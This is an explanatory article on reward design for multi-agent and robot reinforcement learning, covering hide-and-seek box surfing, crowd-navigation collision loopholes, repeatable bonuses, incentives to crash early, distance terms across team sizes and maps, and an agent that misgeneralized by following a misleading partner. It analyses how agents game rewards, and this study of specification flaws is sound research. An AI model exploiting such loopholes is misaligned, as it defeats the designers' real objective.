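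Packt Hub lists two more of these tricks. Hiders removed ramps from the play area by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air.

The reward is a poor guide to such discoveries. OpenAI points out that when agents train against one another, the reward may not show whether both sides are improving or neither is. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Box movement rose only slightly when surfing began, so a designer watching only that measure could easily have missed it. With the default settings, agents needed about 132 million episodes to learn to lock the ramps, and surfing appeared only after nearly three times as many, so a designer who stopped training at the earlier stage would have had no reason to suspect the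 flaw.

The hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter, a counter-strategy that left the physics unchanged. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence.

Whether surfing counts as reward gaming depends on the true objective. The seekers found the hiders, so surfing served the aim of winning the game, but not that of learning skills that would work in the physical world, where nobody can drag a box while standing on it.

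### Exploiting other people's courtesy

If simulated people always step aside in time, a robot that drives straight through a crowd loses nothing under the standard crowd reward described earlier, and it arrives sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 10-step detour reduces the value of reaching the goal by about 10%, so the robot has an incentive to push through. The detours it forces on other people do not affect its reward.

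*Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with this by making simulated people avoid one another but ignore the robot. A robot that drives at them will hit them, so it cannot learn to force everyone to yield. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (2022), which introduced CrowdNav++, uses the same rule for the same reason. The earlier *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018) also made the robot invisible to people, but did so to test how well the robot understood their movements without influencing them. It tested a visible robot too, as a more realistic case.

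The later papers describe aggressive driving as a danger to design against but don't report it as an experimental result, so they don't show how often robots would learn it. Something similar did happen when the evader exploited the net-carrying drones' caution near the walls.

When the robot is invisible to people, it never learns that they may make room for it, and it has to find its own way through even the densest crowd. In CrowdNav++, this probably made the route outside the area more attractive, since the people inside never gave way. *Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation* (2024) compromises by having 80% of people ignore the robot and 20% react to it. The robot cannot count on people to yield, but it still meets some who do. However, each episode has only two to four people, so on average fewer than one reacts.

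People who can't see a robot may also walk into it while it is standing still. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) makes the robot invisible during training and therefore distinguishes between active and passive collisions with people. A collision is active if the robot is moving faster than 0.1 metres per second and the person is within 1.5 metres of it and no more than 45 degrees to either side of straight ahead. The robot receives a penalty of 50 for an active collision and 3.5 for any other collision with a person, which counts as passive.

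This rule avoids punishing the robot heavily for accidents it could not prevent, but its sharp boundaries create loopholes. The robot is penalised 3.5 instead of 50 if it slows to 0.1 metres per second just before hitting someone, or if it clips them at 50 degrees to its direction of travel. In tests of the best version, passive collisions ended only 0.9% of runs, which suggests that the robot did not use these loopholes much. But people in the tests could see the robot and avoid it, so the tests may understate how much it used them in training.

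The reward also encourages the robot to stop for people. When someone is in front of it, a stopped robot gains up to 0.1 per step, with more for closer people. The robot could therefore accumulate reward by standing still. If it stops 0.75 metres from someone, it gains 0.05 per step for yielding and loses 0.02 for taking time, a net gain of 0.03. Over a whole episode of 500 steps, it would gain 15 and then lose 9 for running out of time, a net gain of 6. One of the training scenarios contains groups of people who stand still, so the robot had opportunities to do this.

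Vaglio and colleagues measured yielding as the share of time steps on which the robot had stopped, out of those with someone in front of it. They compared their method, CALF, with a conventional planner called DWA and an earlier learning method called TAGD. They also trained CALF with three different learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TQC. In the table, active collisions include collisions with fixed obstacles:

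| Method | Success | Active collisions | Out of time | Yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 77.7% | 0.9% | 20.1% | 64.5% |
| TAGD | 88.2% | 7.3% | 3.1% | 63.0% |
| CALF with PPO | 95.1% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 32.4% |
| CALF with SAC | 88.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| CALF with TQC | 82.8% | 14.6% | 1.6% | 5.2% |

DWA had the highest yielding score, but Vaglio and colleagues suspect that some of its apparent yielding was freezing, because the planner often ran out of time. DWA was not trained on any reward, so the score has this flaw even when agents have not learned to exploit it. CALF with PPO yielded about half as often and almost always finished, so it had not learned to stand still for the bonus. The version trained with TQC had the same reward but hardly ever yielded and had over four times as many active collisions, so the reward did not reliably produce courteous behavior.

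### Collecting the same bonus again

A bonus for an intermediate step gives agents a reason to repeat that step, as in the back-and-forth cycles described earlier. In Overcooked, a cook needs a dish to serve soup, so a designer might add a bonus of 3 each time a cook picks one up. A cook could then put the dish on a counter and pick it up again. Each repetition takes two moves, so in an episode of 400 moves the cook could collect about 600 in bonuses, as much as the reward for delivering 30 soups.

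Overcooked-AI, a widely used open-source version of the game, guards against this. A cook gets the bonus only for taking a new dish from the dispenser, and only if there are no dishes on the counters and the cooks are holding fewer dishes than there are pots in use. Once a cook puts a dish on a counter, neither cook can earn another bonus until someone picks it up, and they can get rid of it only by serving soup in it.

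Capping the number of bonuses would also stop the endless loop, but the cooks could still collect every bonus allowed without making any soup. Tying each new bonus to progress on the task prevents this.

### Ending the episode early

If an agent loses reward at every step, it may do best to end the episode as soon as possible, even by failing. Suppose an agent loses c per step and cannot succeed. In an endless episode, its discounted losses add up to c/(1 − γ). If crashing ends the episode and the penalty for crashing is smaller than this, the agent gets a higher return by crashing.

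Each net-carrying drone loses up to 0.088 per step for time and distance together, while touching a teammate ends the episode and carries a penalty of 10. Without discounting, a drone at the greatest possible distance would lose less by crashing into a teammate than by continuing if more than 113 steps remained. With a discount factor of 0.99, its losses from continuing would never exceed 8.8, so crashing would be worse. If the penalty were 5 instead of 10, crashing would be better with 84 or more steps left, even with that discount factor.

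A distance penalty gives agents more reason to end an episode early by failing, because those farthest from the goal lose the most per step and so gain the most by giving up. A designer can check for this problem by comparing the penalty for each kind of failure with the most an agent could lose by carrying on.

Vaglio and colleagues' reward can give a stuck robot an incentive to let someone walk into it. The penalty for running out of time is 9, while the penalty for such a passive collision is only 3.5, and the collision also ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, being hit would be better for the robot than waiting if fewer than about 150 steps remained. The robot does not observe how much time is left, which makes this harder to exploit. Raising the passive collision penalty to 9 would remove the incentive, but it would also penalize the robot more for collisions that were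 not its fault.

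## New maps, crowd densities and team sizes

A distance-based reward term that helps agents on one map or in one size of team may hinder them on a different map or in a different size of team. For a term based on the distance between teammates, the most direct test of this is in simulated football.

### Spreading out in simulated football

In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) rewarded football players for staying apart. The game takes place on a small square pitch, where a team of keepers tries to keep the ball from takers, who have one player fewer. Devlin's doctoral thesis, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2013), describes the experiments in more detail. The keepers learn in KeepAway and the takers learn in TakeAway, while the opposing team follows a fixed program.

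Spreading out makes sense for both teams. Keepers who stand apart give the player with the ball more angles for a pass, and takers who stand apart can block more of those passes. For three keepers, the potential is

Φ(s) = dist(K₁, K₂) + dist(K₁, K₃),

where K₁ is the keeper closest to the ball, and K₂ and K₃ are the next closest. The discount factor is 1, so the shaping reward is simply the change in this sum, which Devlin doubled. If the distances grow by 3 metres in total, the reward is 6. Takers received twice the change in their own separation. The abstract of *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, a journal paper on the same game, describes the aim as keeping a minimum distance from teammates. However, the potential contains no minimum and keeps rising as players move apart.

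Each player learned independently with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next. Every 15 simulator cycles, a taker chose whether to tackle the keeper with the ball or mark another keeper. Its reward was −1 per cycle and +10 when the episode ended. Devlin repeated each experiment 30 times and judged takers by how quickly they won the ball, so the separation reward could not inflate their scores.

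Keepers with the separation reward held the ball significantly longer on a 20 by 20 metre pitch. The takers' results depended on the size of the pitch and the team:

| Takers v keepers | Pitch | Takers with the separation reward, compared with takers without shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 v 3 | 20 × 20 m, 30 × 30 m | No significant difference |
| 2 v 3 | 40 × 40 m | Better at first, equal after 2 hours of training, significantly worse by 8 hours |
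| 2 v 3 | 50 × 50 m | Better for up to about 8 hours, then equal |
| 3 v 4 | 40 × 40 m, 50 × 50 m | Significantly better |
| 4 v 5 | 40 × 40 m, 50 × 50 m | Significantly better |

On the two smallest pitches, takers without shaping soon learned to play well, so shaping had little to improve. The result at 40 metres is more troubling, because a designer who stopped training after an hour would have chosen the reward that turned out worse. Potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria of a game unchanged but can steer learners towards a worse one. The 2011 paper warns of this, but its graphs cover only 50-metre pitches, and the loss at 40 metres appears in the thesis.

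Devlin ran many separate significance tests, which makes chance findings more likely. The advantage for three takers at 40 metres is very unlikely to be a chance finding (p = 3 × 10⁻⁸), but the evidence for the loss with two takers is weaker (p < 0.005).

Devlin also tested a reward that encouraged one taker to tackle and the others to mark, both alone and combined with the separation reward. With more than two takers, the separation reward alone worked best. The roles suited a team of two, but in larger teams the markers kept switching between keepers.

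In the combined version for two takers, the best weight Devlin found for separation was 3 on the 40-metre pitch and 0.25 on the 50-metre pitch, a 12-fold drop for a pitch only 25% wider. Dividing all distances by the pitch width would have reduced the effective weight only from 3 to 2.4, so this could not have replaced tuning. The thesis does not give the full range of weights tried or show how sharply performance depended on them, so the factor of 12 is only a rough guide.

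Devlin trained new players for every pitch and team size, so the experiments test the reward design and not frozen policies.

### How a distance term changes with team size

A team of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 agents form 3 pairs and 10 agents form 45. Suppose robots have to meet, and the team's reward falls by 0.01 per step for each metre between each pair. If the robots are 10 metres apart on average, a team of three loses 0.3 per step and a team of ten loses 4.5. A reward of 12 for meeting then offsets 40 steps of penalties for the team of three, but fewer than 3 steps for the team of ten.

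Using the mean distance instead of the sum keeps the total penalty steady, but it weakens each agent's influence on the reward:

| Quantity | 3 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over pairs, at an average distance of 10 m | 30 | 450 |
| Mean over pairs | 10 | 10 |
| Fall in the sum if one agent moves 1 m closer to every teammate | 2 | 9 |
| Fall in the mean for the same move | 0.67 | 0.2 |

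This weaker influence makes credit assignment harder still in a large team with a shared reward.

A penalty based on the minimum distance between any agent and the target scales differently again. If n agents stand at random points in an arena of fixed size, the typical distance from the target to the nearest agent shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With forty pursuers, the nearest would on average be about half as far from the prey as with ten, so the distance penalty would be about half as large even if the pursuers played no better.

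Arena size also matters. If the arena grows with the team so that the space per agent stays the same, the minimum distance to a target stays roughly constant, but the mean distance between agents grows with √n. Going from 3 agents to 10 would multiply that mean by about 1.8 and the sum of distances over all pairs by about 27. A designer therefore has to know whether a larger team will also be more crowded before choosing how to scale the term.

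This may have affected the football results. Devlin gives a single weight of 2 for the takers' separation reward. If the takers' potential measured the distances from one taker to each of the others, as the keepers' did, it contained one distance when there were two takers and three when there were four. The shaping would then have been stronger with larger teams, which could explain part of the improvement with those teams.

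Rewards are also a poor way to compare teams of different sizes. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026), researchers trained four agents on Simple Spread and then ran the frozen policy with two to eight agents. The reward fell steadily as the team grew, which the researchers expected because each additional agent adds penalties. The fall alone is therefore not evidence of worse coordination. Counting the landmarks covered or comparing the results with those of agents trained at each size would be more informative.

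### Frozen policies in larger and smaller teams

Hüttenrauch, Šošić and Neumann dealt with the scaling problem in the reward itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems* (2018), they trained simulated robots to gather at one point in an arena 100 units wide. The shared reward at each step was

R = −(mean over all pairs of min(dᵢⱼ, d_c))/d_c − 0.001‖a‖.

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between robots i and j, d_c is a cut-off distance, and ‖a‖ is the size of the robots' control signals. The distance part always lies between −1 and 0, however many robots there are. The cut-off was 100 when the robots could all sense one another and 40 when they could sense only neighbours within 40 units. With the shorter cut-off, a pair more than 40 units apart earned nothing for moving closer until it came within range.

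The researchers trained the policies with 20 robots and then tested them with other group sizes, without further training. With 100 robots that could all sense one another, the policies still brought the group together. With ten robots that had limited sensing, performance fell because the robots were less likely to find one another.

They also trained ten pursuers to catch an evader that moved twice as fast. The reward was minus the distance from the evader to the closest pursuer, divided by the largest possible distance, so it too stayed between −1 and 0 for any number of pursuers. The arena wrapped around at the edges, so the pursuers could not trap the evader in a corner. They learned to form a circle around it and close in.

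Teams of 20 and 50 using the same frozen policy caught the evader faster than teams of ten. Teams of five still tried to form a circle, but they struggled because it had gaps large enough for the evader to escape through. Normalising the reward could not prevent this, because the frozen pursuers no longer used the reward and their tactic needed more pursuers.

Even with ten pursuers, only 10 of 16 training runs with the best-performing network produced a policy that caught the evader. The other six produced policies that circled it without catching it. These pursuers would have earned more by closing in, because they lost reward at every step until a catch ended the episode. So, like the prey that waited in corners, they were not quite gaming the reward.

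In a harder version with 50 pursuers and 5 evaders, Hüttenrauch and colleagues rewarded only catches, and the pursuers still learned to catch evaders. A large team may not always need a distance term in its reward, perhaps because untrained pursuers catch an evader by chance more often when there are many of them.

A policy can transfer to other team sizes without any distance term. Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026), in *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes*, trained four agents to collect objects on a grid. Each agent gained 1 for an object in its assigned area and lost 1 for a collision. The researchers then copied one agent's policy to every member of teams of three, four and five, and compared these with teams trained at each size:

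| Team size | Reward, trained at this size | Reward, copied policy | Objects, trained at this size | Objects, copied policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103.1 | 116.1 | 117.8 | 117.6 |
| 4 | 141.5 | 131.5 | 143.8 | 134.1 |
| 5 | 145.6 | 140.3 | 150.0 | 145.8 |

The comparison for four agents isolates the effect of copying, which reduced the reward by 7%. With five agents the loss was only 4%, so there is no sign that the extra agent caused further harm. The gain for three agents probably reflects longer training, since the copied policy came from 30,000 episodes, while the three-agent teams trained for 10,000. Both kinds of team collected the same number of objects, but Takahagi and colleagues suggest that the agents with the copied policy were better at avoiding collisions.

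Further training improved the copied policy. Teams of five that started from it and trained for another 5,000 episodes earned 2% more than teams trained from scratch for 50,000. The reported saving of up to 90% leaves out the 30,000 episodes used to train the original policy.

These teams were close in size to the original, and all worked on the same map. The network design also affects transfer. *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025) tested two kinds of network that accept any number of agents. Policies trained with four agents transferred well to other team sizes with one network and did much worse with the other. The reward is therefore only one possible cause when a team fails at a new size.

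### Denser crowds

A robot in a crowd faces a similar scaling problem, because a penalty summed over nearby people grows with the number of people. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a robot among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in an area of 3 by 3 metres. They then tested the frozen policy with up to 21, a density 31% above the highest in training. The shaping reward came from the potential

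Φ = −w·(distance to the goal) − η·(total cost of being close to people),

where w is a weight and η is a factor that falls as more people come near the robot. Without η, the cost of closeness could outweigh progress towards the goal in a dense crowd, and the robot might learn to stand still.

The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without touching anyone. Each figure comes from 500 test runs:

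| Version | 15 people | 17 people | 19 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 95.6% | 92.6% | 88.0% | 79.6% |
| Shaping without density scaling | 93.2% | 91.6% | 90.8% | 80.4% |
| Shaping with density scaling | 94.8% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 86.4% |
| The same, but with no cap on the number of people observed | 94.8% | 25.4% | 5.6% | 2.0% |

With 15 people, shaping brought no benefit, so a designer who tested the robot only at the densities used in training would have had no reason to include or scale it. With 21 people, the scaled version succeeded 6 percentage points more often than the unscaled one. That difference is fairly small, and some of it may be due to luck in training, since the researchers do not report training several robots per version.

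The robot's observations mattered far more. The full version gives the robot the positions of a fixed number of the nearest people, in order of distance. Without this cap, inputs that were always blank in training began to contain data once the crowd exceeded 16 people, and success collapsed. Both versions used the same reward, so the failure was a loss of skill, and changing the distance term would not have fixed it.

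With the full method, the robot was almost stationary less than 1% of the time and reached its goal in over 98% of runs at every density. Its failures with 21 people were therefore mostly collisions. ORCA, the rule-based planner, reached the goal without a collision in 74.8% of runs at that density and froze more often, although it was given everyone's exact position and speed.

Scaling a penalty by the number of neighbours can encourage a robot to disturb more people. Zhang and colleagues require only that η does not rise as the crowd thickens, so a designer could divide the total penalty by the number of people nearby. A robot penalised 0.6 for being close to one person could then move within range of a second, adding 0.2 to the total, and reduce its penalty from 0.6 to 0.4. Dividing by the square root of that number would give about 0.57, which weakens this incentive but does not remove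 it.

### Unfamiliar maps

How well closeness predicts a catch depends heavily on the map. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* tested two pursuers on ten maps that they had not met in training, most of them street networks around famous places. Their opponent was an evader that delayed capture for as long as possible. The researchers compared trained pursuers with pursuers that always took the shortest path towards the evader. The share of 500 games that ended in a catch within 128 steps was, on seven of the maps:

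| Map | Trained pursuers | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 grid | 100% | 100% |
| Scotland Yard board game | 99% | 17% |
| Eiffel Tower | 97% | 81% |
| Big Ben | 91% | 13% |
| Sagrada Familia | 66% | 4% |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 62% | 2% |
| The Bund | 60% | 13% |

Pursuers that played perfectly caught the evader in every game on every map, so the lower figures reflect weaker play, not maps where capture is impossible. The shortest-path rule is not a trained policy, but at each step it does what a reward for reducing path distance encourages. On most of the street maps the rule rarely caught the evader, so a designer who tested it only on the grid would wrongly conclude that closing the distance is enough.

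The trained pursuers received a reward only for a catch, but training also pushed them to imitate perfect pursuers. They trained against perfect evaders on maps made from 76 computer-generated dungeons. Their inputs included path distances to all the agents, though the reward did not depend on distance. When the researchers replaced these distances with plain coordinates, the pursuers did much worse on new maps.

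*Beyond Specialization* (2026) found a similar result for single robots. A robot trained on a mixture of maps still ran out of time in 19.1% of its maze runs because it did not commit to a long detour when the direct way was blocked. The most effective change was adding the direction of the next point on a planned route to the robot's inputs.

Policies for large teams can also work on new maps. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) describes a policy for agents that receive a new destination whenever they complete a task. On three large maps with more obstacles than its training maps, the policy completed more tasks per step on average, without retraining, than any other method tested. Training on varied maps appears to matter, however. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile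 Robots* (2025), policies trained on only a few layouts transferred poorly to others.

The number of agents in training can affect how well a policy handles new maps. Earle, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem*, trained agents to build mazes by placing walls and open tiles. All agents shared a proxy reward for making the longest route through the maze longer while keeping the open tiles connected. They trained on 16 by 16 maps. The researchers then compared one agent with a team of three that made the same total number of moves and received the same number of reward calculations:

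| Test map | One agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 square, as in training | 46.3 | 44.5 |
| 32 by 32 square | 125.4 | 125.0 |
| Random rectangle, up to 32 wide | 15.7 | 41.5 |

The single agent and the team did about equally well on squares, even large ones, but the team earned over twice as much reward on rectangles. Earle and colleagues suggest that agents in a team learn to build small sections that fit anywhere, while a single agent depends more on the overall shape of the map. Scores were higher on the larger square, but a bigger map has room for a longer route, so this does not mean that the agents built better mazes there. The scores are also the proxy reward itself, so they measure how well route-building transferred, not whether the mazes were good to play.

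## New partners, opponents and pedestrians

In training, a policy adapts to the habits of its co-players, and it can fail when those habits change. A robot working alone among shelves and walls doesn't have this problem.

The habits that agents learn by training together can be arbitrary. Suppose one pair of drones learns to keep left when they meet head-on, while another pair, trained separately, learns to keep right. Both pairs earn the full reward, but a drone from one pair will collide with a drone from the other.

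### An agent that followed the wrong partner

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that learned to follow its partner, although its reward did not depend on the partner. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, explain how they trained it. The agent moves through a simulated landscape with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in a repeating order. The order changes between episodes, and the agent is not told what it is. The agent gains 1 for the first sphere it enters and for each correct one after that, and loses 1 for each wrong one. The reverse order also counts as correct. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in 12.

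During training, a scripted bot called the expert visits the spheres in the correct order. It disappears and reappears at random, which gives the agent a reason to remember the route. The researchers also trained the agent's network to predict the expert's position relative to the agent. The prediction error is an auxiliary loss, a training signal that shapes what the network represents but adds nothing to the reward. Agents trained without this loss scored zero. Agents trained without an expert also scored zero, because they learned to avoid the spheres.

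Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 tests with each kind of partner in worlds 32 metres square. The agent kept following the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy. Under the reward rule, following it to ten spheres earns 1 and then loses 9, for a total of −8, whereas standing still earns 0. The agent's network receives past rewards as an input, so the agent had the information it needed to stop following.

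This behaviour was skilful but scored very badly on the training reward, which suggests that the agent had learned the wrong goal rather than that the reward was flawed. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck in one place.

Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent could not solve the task when the bot was absent from the start, so it may have followed the bot because it had never learned to work out the order by itself. But an earlier paper on the same agent, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), describes an episode in which the bot led correctly for 900 steps and then incorrectly, and the agent kept following it. The agent could have stayed on the correct route, because it does so when the bot disappears after a correct demonstration.

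The case shows that agents can learn to seek closeness without any distance term in the reward, because staying near the expert reliably led to reward in training. A designer can't rule out this kind of behaviour just by inspecting the reward formula. Closeness was probably not the agent's only learned goal. It also repeated a wrong route after the bot had gone, which fits copying the partner better than staying near it. The auxiliary loss may have encouraged the agent to rely on its partner, but agents trained without that loss learned nothing useful, so the experiments don't show whether a less dependent agent could have learned the task in another way.

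The training schedule also kept the agent dependent. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent used the expert with the formula

½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E,

where E is the expert's score and the other terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 0.75. One that also remembers perfectly scores 1, and one that needs no expert scores about 0. In a simple world of fixed difficulty, the agent eventually learned to find the order by experimenting, and this measure fell towards 0. For the agent that Shah and colleagues tested, the training program made the worlds harder whenever the measure rose above a threshold, so the expert stayed useful.

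Bhoopchand and colleagues call the result unsurprising because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. In the earlier paper's tests, the agent could still follow an expert when noise made up half of the expert's movements, although it had encountered no such noise in training. But it had never encountered a competent partner with a different aim.

### Pedestrians who walk differently

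In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested robots among pedestrians who behaved differently from those in training. The robots trained in the same simulated crowd as CrowdNav++, where people ignore the robot. A robot gained 10 points for reaching its goal and 2 for each metre of progress, and lost 20 for a collision.

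Yao and colleagues limit how far a robot may intrude on people's space, instead of subtracting a hand-weighted penalty for closeness. They draw a circle around each person that leaves a gap of 25 centimetres between robot and person, and further circles around the person's predicted positions one and two steps later. The intrusion at each step is the robot's greatest depth inside any circle. They train the policy to earn the most reward while keeping its average total intrusion per episode to a chosen limit.

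The limit works through a penalty whose weight, λ, adjusts itself. The learning algorithm rates each action by

(A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ),

where A_R is the extra reward the action brings compared with the policy's usual behaviour, and A_C is the extra intrusion. λ rises while the robot intrudes more than the limit allows and falls while it intrudes less. The designer therefore chooses an amount of intrusion, and training finds the weight that produces it.

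The circles around predicted positions grow when people become hard to predict. If a person turns up outside the circle, its radius grows by 0.9γ. Otherwise it shrinks by 0.1γ. The radius therefore stays steady on average when one prediction in ten misses. With γ = 0.05, it grows by 4.5 centimetres after a miss and otherwise shrinks by half a centimetre. The method runs three such estimates of the radius, which adjust at different speeds, and favours those that have recently done best.

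The margins keep adapting after training, and the robot receives them as inputs. λ has no effect once the policy is frozen, so the limit guarantees nothing about intrusions in an unfamiliar crowd. The robot can rely only on what it learned in training about keeping clear of people when the margins are wide.

Yao and colleagues changed the crowd in three ways. They let 20% of people walk at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. They replaced ORCA, the rule that moved the pedestrians in training, with the social force model, which treats people as if they pushed one another away. Finally, they had people walk in tight groups. The table shows success rates over 1,250 test runs, averaged over three trained robots for the learning methods:

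| Method | As in training | Fast walkers | Social force model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force planner | 15.6% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| ORCA planner | 67.8% | 60.3% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Predictive planner (MPC) | 73.8% | 49.8% | 89.8% | 69.1% |
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1% | 69.7% | 91.3% | 75.7% |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.1% | 73.2% | 92.5% | 81.8% |
| Standard learning, no margins | 92.7% | 74.2% | 95.7% | 71.1% |
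| Standard learning, with margins | 94.1% | 77.0% | 97.4% | 83.1% |
| Limit, straight-line predictions | 96.0% | 87.1% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Limit, learned predictions | 96.9% | 87.2% | 99.0% | 94.1% |

(For groups, the paper's text gives the version with margins, not the one without, as the weaker of the two standard learners.)

With fast walkers, the robots with a limit lost 9 to 10 percentage points, clearly less than the 13 to 19 lost by the other learning methods. But collisions for the best version still rose from 2.9% of runs to 12.8%.

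The social force model made the task easier for every method except the social force planner. In Yao and colleagues' recordings, ORCA pedestrians turn more sharply and pass closer to one another than social force pedestrians do, so the robots had trained with the more difficult crowd. A change in co-players' behaviour can make the task easier or harder, so a robot that passes one such test may simply have met an easier crowd.

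In a related test, the direction of the change mattered greatly. Robots trained among people who avoided them succeeded in 99.1% of runs with such people but in only 50.5% of runs with people who ignored them, colliding in the rest. Robots trained among people who ignored them succeeded in 99.9% of runs with people who avoided them. This supports the practice, described earlier, of making the robot invisible to people during training.

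The limit made the robot less efficient. The best version took 17.5 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 13.4 seconds for standard learning with margins, and its path was 22% longer. Tripling the limit cut the time to about 13 seconds but more than doubled the collision rate, from 2.8% to 6.2%. In one illustrated run, the robot moved out of the crowd at the start, so some of its success may depend on open space around the crowd.

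The comparison also does not show whether a limit works better than a penalty. The reward that Yao and colleagues list has no penalty for intrusions, so apparently only the risk of collision discouraged intrusions in standard learning with margins.

### Staying close to one person and clear of the rest

*Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study with some of the same researchers, makes the missing comparison. The researchers trained a robot to follow one person through a walled space, up to 20 metres on each side, with obstacles and 39 other people. The robot has to stay close to the person, but being close also risks a collision. It fails if it hits anything or if the person gets more than 5 metres away.

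The reward depends only on whether the robot succeeds, collides or loses the person it is following. Separate limits control how far beyond 1 metre it is from that person, its intrusions into other people's space, and its approaches to within half a metre of an obstacle. The limits for other people and obstacles are maximums, but the limit for the person it follows is a target, because a robot that minimised the distance would crowd that person. If the robot follows more closely than the target, the weight on distance falls and can become negative, and training then favours keeping a greater distance.

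Gong and colleagues compared this robot with one that had the same network and safety margins but a single reward with weighted penalties. They tried to make each robot more cautious or a closer follower:

| Setting | Collisions with people | Person lost | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits, cautious | 8.8% | 10.1% | 2.54 m |
| Limits, balanced | 10.7% | 5.8% | 2.35 m |
| Limits, close following | 14.2% | 3.2% | 2.23 m |
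| Penalties, weight on people doubled | 12.8% | 7.7% | 2.28 m |
| Penalties, equal weights | 12.9% | 8.1% | 2.26 m |
| Penalties, weight on following doubled | 15.4% | 8.7% | 2.26 m |

Changing the limits had the intended effects, but doubling the weight on following left the average distance unchanged, and the robot lost the person slightly more often. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers moved two limits at once, in opposite directions, but doubled only one weight at a time. They also don't report training several robots per setting, so the smaller differences could be chance. Still, the result illustrates how hard it is to predict the effect of a weight on a distance term.

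They then tested the robots in new settings without retraining. HEIGHT is an earlier learning method that they adapted to the task:

| Setting | Limits | Weighted penalties | HEIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 71.6% | 52.3% |
| Corridor with 20 people | 89.8% | 83.0% | 56.2% |
| 15% fast walkers | 70.6% | 68.5% | 47.0% |
| Social force model | 64.3% | 60.6% | 35.8% |
| Groups | 59.7% | 56.0% | 36.3% |

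Limits beat weighted penalties in every setting, but their lead fell from 6.5 percentage points in the training setting to between 2 and 4 in the three crowds whose pedestrians behaved differently. Replacing penalties with limits therefore helped less with unfamiliar pedestrians than one might expect from the larger margins Yao and colleagues reported.

The social force model made it easier for a robot to cross a crowd but harder for it to follow a person. Gong and colleagues note that people in this model change speed more and bunch together in dense scenes. A robot with a fixed goal can go round a group, but a robot that has to stay near someone inside the group may not be able to.

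On a real robot, 7 of 10 runs succeeded. The researchers attribute the failures to missed obstacles, misjudged walls and a person who walked faster than the robot could drive.

### Strangers in Melting Pot

Crowd tests vary how people move but not their goals. Melting Pot, a test suite that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, also includes co-players with different goals. It has more than 80 tests set in 21 small environments, some cooperative, some competitive and many in between. Researchers train a group of agents in one environment, freeze their policies and mix them with bots that were not part of their training.

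In some tests, the trained agents are the majority and must cope with a few unfamiliar agents. In others, a few trained agents join a majority of bots and must fit in with their conventions. Other tests fill a world with copies of a single agent, which shows whether it depends on others to do part of the work. In a chemistry game, for instance, one group did well in training but badly when every player was a copy of the same member, because some members had specialised.

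Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, using either individual rewards or a reward shared by the whole group. In two coordination games, agents using two of the algorithms scored about as well in training with shared rewards as with individual ones. With unfamiliar agents, however, those trained on shared rewards scored closer to random play. They had trained only with cooperators, so bots that defected could exploit them.

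The result was the opposite in Clean Up, where players gain reward by harvesting berries, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Only agents trained with shared rewards did significantly better than random. Overall, individual rewards produced better scores with strangers, but neither choice was best in every world.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition in four of the worlds. In the final, 23 teams faced 51 tests with bots they could not inspect, and eight teams beat the best earlier method. The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of trained policies. The researchers think rules worked well because people can understand the games fairly easily and the teams could watch the rules in action and refine them.

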